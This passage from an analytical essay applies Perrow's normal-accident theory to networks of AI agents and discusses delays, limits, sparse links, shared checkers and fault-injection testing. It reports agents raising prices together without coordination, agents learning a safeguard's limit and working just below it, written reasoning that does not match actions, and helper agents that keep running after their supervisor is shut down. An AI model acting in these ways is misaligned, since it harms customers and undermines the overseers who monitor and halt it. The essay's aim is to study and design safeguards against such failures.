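They found such failures repeatedly. But they designed the workplaces to bring out risks from a list of 13 they had drawn up beforehand, so the results do not show how often such failures would occur in real firms. Failures on a published list are also no longer unexpected, so if a firm reads the list and does nothing, the next breach of the cap will look more like a known fault left unrepaired than a normal accident.

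### When the parts have goals

Perrow refused to call the 2008 financial meltdown a normal accident because people had knowingly exposed others to risk. Unlike a valve that sticks at a nuclear plant, an AI agent works towards a goal that somebody gave it, and it may reach that goal in a way that harms others.

Suppose several sellers each tell an agent to maximize profit. The agents find that rivals match every price cut and follow most price rises, so they all charge more without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues report that researchers have produced this behaviour in simulations with language models. They also cite a study by Assad and colleagues of simpler pricing programs at German petrol stations. Margins rose by roughly 36 per cent where two or three stations competed and had adopted the programs.

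Perrow's objection concerns the people who profit, so it applies whether or not an agent "knows" what it is doing. A seller who did not expect the higher prices can fairly call them an accident at first, but that defence weakens with every month that the seller knows about the margins and leaves the agent running. A developer who uses those margins to sell the agent cannot call the higher prices an accident.

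So the theory still applies to networks of agents that have goals, but the goals make an accident harder to classify. Investigators would have more evidence than they had after 2008, because an owner's instructions to an agent are in writing and the agent often writes out its reasoning before it acts. Reid and colleagues caution that this written reasoning does not always match what the model does.

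An agent trying to finish a task may also learn where a safeguard's limit lies and work just below it, whereas a valve does not adapt to the alarm that monitors it. Treating failures as random could therefore make reliability estimates too optimistic.

### Delays and limits

Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on a market. In the earlier example, adding five minutes to each step cut the coupling from 1.67 to 0.48. A job with 20 steps would take 100 minutes longer. Delaying only the two irreversible steps, such as an order and a payment, would add ten minutes, but the error would keep spreading among the agents in the meantime.

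A delay is useless if nobody is watching, and a firm that waits may lose business to one that does not. The delay should probably also vary from agent to agent, because a fixed delay only postpones a simultaneous rush. Varied delays prevented most crashes in the simulated market when there were 400 agents.

Limits work even when nobody understands the fault, but limiting each agent does not keep the whole network within a limit. If five service agents may each pay a customer $100 and the company's cap is $300, the customer can collect $500 without any agent breaking its own limit. Enforcing the cap requires a shared record of payments, which closes this gap but adds a shared part, the second item on Perrow's list. All five agents depend on the record, so if it fails, they have to stop paying or pay without knowing the total. Even if it works, two agents that check it at the same moment may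 both find $100 left under the cap and pay it, unless the record makes one of them wait.

### Different triggers and different models

Agents that all stop or switch in response to the same signal can create the disturbance they are reacting to. The 2026 report describes shopping agents that all move to whichever seller is cheapest. A small price cut brings a seller many customers at once, the seller raises the price, and the agents leave together for the next seller. Giving agents different thresholds for switching would spread these moves out, though customers whose agents switched late would pay more.

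For shared resources, such as a limited supply of computing services, Reid and colleagues want circuit breakers with thresholds that the participants cannot see, so that agents cannot exploit them. Hiding the thresholds would also weaken any magnet effect. But owners who cannot tell when a network will halt may hold back just when others need them, as some firms did in the Flash Crash when they were unsure which trades would be cancelled. A compromise would be to publish the rule and a range for the threshold but keep the exact value secret.

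The usual remedy for faults in a shared model is to use diverse models. These cost more to test and maintain, and agents on different models may read the same message differently. The models may also be less diverse than they look. Kim and colleagues, cited in the 2026 report, compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On questions with four options, unrelated errors would match a third of the time. In the AI Village, the false list spread among the agents even though they came from different companies.

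Supervising agents can have the same problem. Bisconti and colleagues warn that an agent assigned to check others may share their faults if it runs on a similar model, and that several supervisors may come to agree with one another. An operator who can afford a second model may therefore do better to use it for the checker than for the workers. A simple program that compares totals may be better still, because other agents cannot persuade it to change its answer.

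### Fewer and narrower links

An owner could divide 1,000 agents into ten teams of 100 and allow one link between each pair of teams. This would reduce the number of possible links from 499,500 to 49,545, and an error could leave a team only through one of its nine links to other teams. The agents at those links would become bottlenecks, and if one failed, it would break the only direct link between two teams.

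Links between agents carry corrections as well as errors. Bisconti and colleagues note that a sparse network slows the spread of a mistake but also makes it harder for the group to correct it. If nine teams have a false figure and a tenth has the true one, sparse links delay the error in reaching the tenth team, but they also delay the correction in reaching the other nine. The case for sparse links is therefore stronger when an error can quickly do lasting harm than when agents are pooling evidence on a question that can wait.

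Restricting what agents can send each other often has fewer drawbacks than removing the link between them. Agents can exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text, which Reid and colleagues consider one of the most effective measures available. An empty field makes an agent ask for the missing detail, whereas with free text it might guess. However, two agents can use a form correctly and still interpret an entry differently. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer's agent orders 18 of an item called "coffee" for 03-07-2026, meaning 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent interprets the order as 18 crates on 3 July.

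When agents belong to many owners, nobody may be able to apply this advice. An owner can restrict which outside agents its own agents contact, but it cannot control the links among those outside agents.

### Testing safeguards together

The main lesson from the market accidents is that safeguards that work individually may interfere with one another, so a network's owner should test them together. Reid and colleagues recommend injecting faults where agents interact, for instance by removing a helper agent, corrupting a message or making two tools return contradictory results, and then recording whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

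The number of tests needed rises quickly with the number of safeguards. Ten safeguards that can each work or fail have 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs repeated tests because agents behave differently from run to run. If a combination causes an accident in 1 per cent of runs, a tester who tries it 100 times has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no accident, and even 300 runs leave a 5 per cent chance. Testing every combination 300 times would take 307,200 runs. Testing only the 45 combinations in which exactly two safeguards fail would take 13,500 runs, but it would miss any accident that requires three or more failures.

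Ma and colleagues automate part of the work. One program examines the record of a failed run and proposes a change, a second makes the change, and a third reviews it before the workplace runs again. They also record separately whether a failure occurred, whether something stopped it and whether it did harm. Those counts would include the failures that a safeguard caught, which accident reports leave out. But the programs that diagnose and review are also AI agents, so they may overlook the same things as the agents they inspect.

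Tests are harder to arrange when the agents belong to several owners. A firm can build stand-ins for its partners' agents, but the results then depend on its guesses about how those agents behave. Joint tests would be more realistic, but they would require competitors to reveal how their agents behave under stress.

### What software allows and a reactor does not

A sceptic can object that this argument relies too heavily on the comparison with nuclear plants. An overheating reactor core keeps producing heat after operators shut it down, but a program's owner can pause it, read its log and run it again. If those steps are easy, a network of agents has more slack than any system Perrow studied, and there is little need to add delays or limit the links between agents.

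Pausing is an advantage only if it reaches every agent. Reid and colleagues describe an owner who shuts down a supervising agent while the helpers it started keep running unnoticed. They recommend that a shutdown signal pass automatically from each agent to those it started, and that every agent have a time limit in case the signal fails. No equivalent exists for agents with different owners. When a fault spreads through a tool registry or marketplace that many firms use, no single operator can halt it, and one that tried might face claims for the interruption. Pausing also does not reverse payments already made or recall goods already shipped.

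Logs would have helped Bookstaber, who had no record of what the hedge funds held in August 2007. A complete log can show which agent did what if all the agents have one owner. When they belong to different firms, each firm keeps its own records, and there may be no one who can combine them. Even with complete records, some failures have no decisive step, because many reasonable actions caused them together.

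Software differs from a reactor most in that its accidents can be replayed, but this part of the objection needs the most care because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different results. An investigator who replays an accident once and sees nothing go wrong has learned little. If the log includes every reply from the models and tools, however, the investigator can reproduce the run exactly up to a chosen step, change one safeguard, and let the agents continue from there several hundred times. That would show how often the accident happens with and without the safeguard, a comparison nobody could make for Three Mile Island or the Flash Crash. This method works best where one organization owns all the agents. When some belong to other firms, the investigator can replay what those agents sent but can only guess how they would have answered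 something new.
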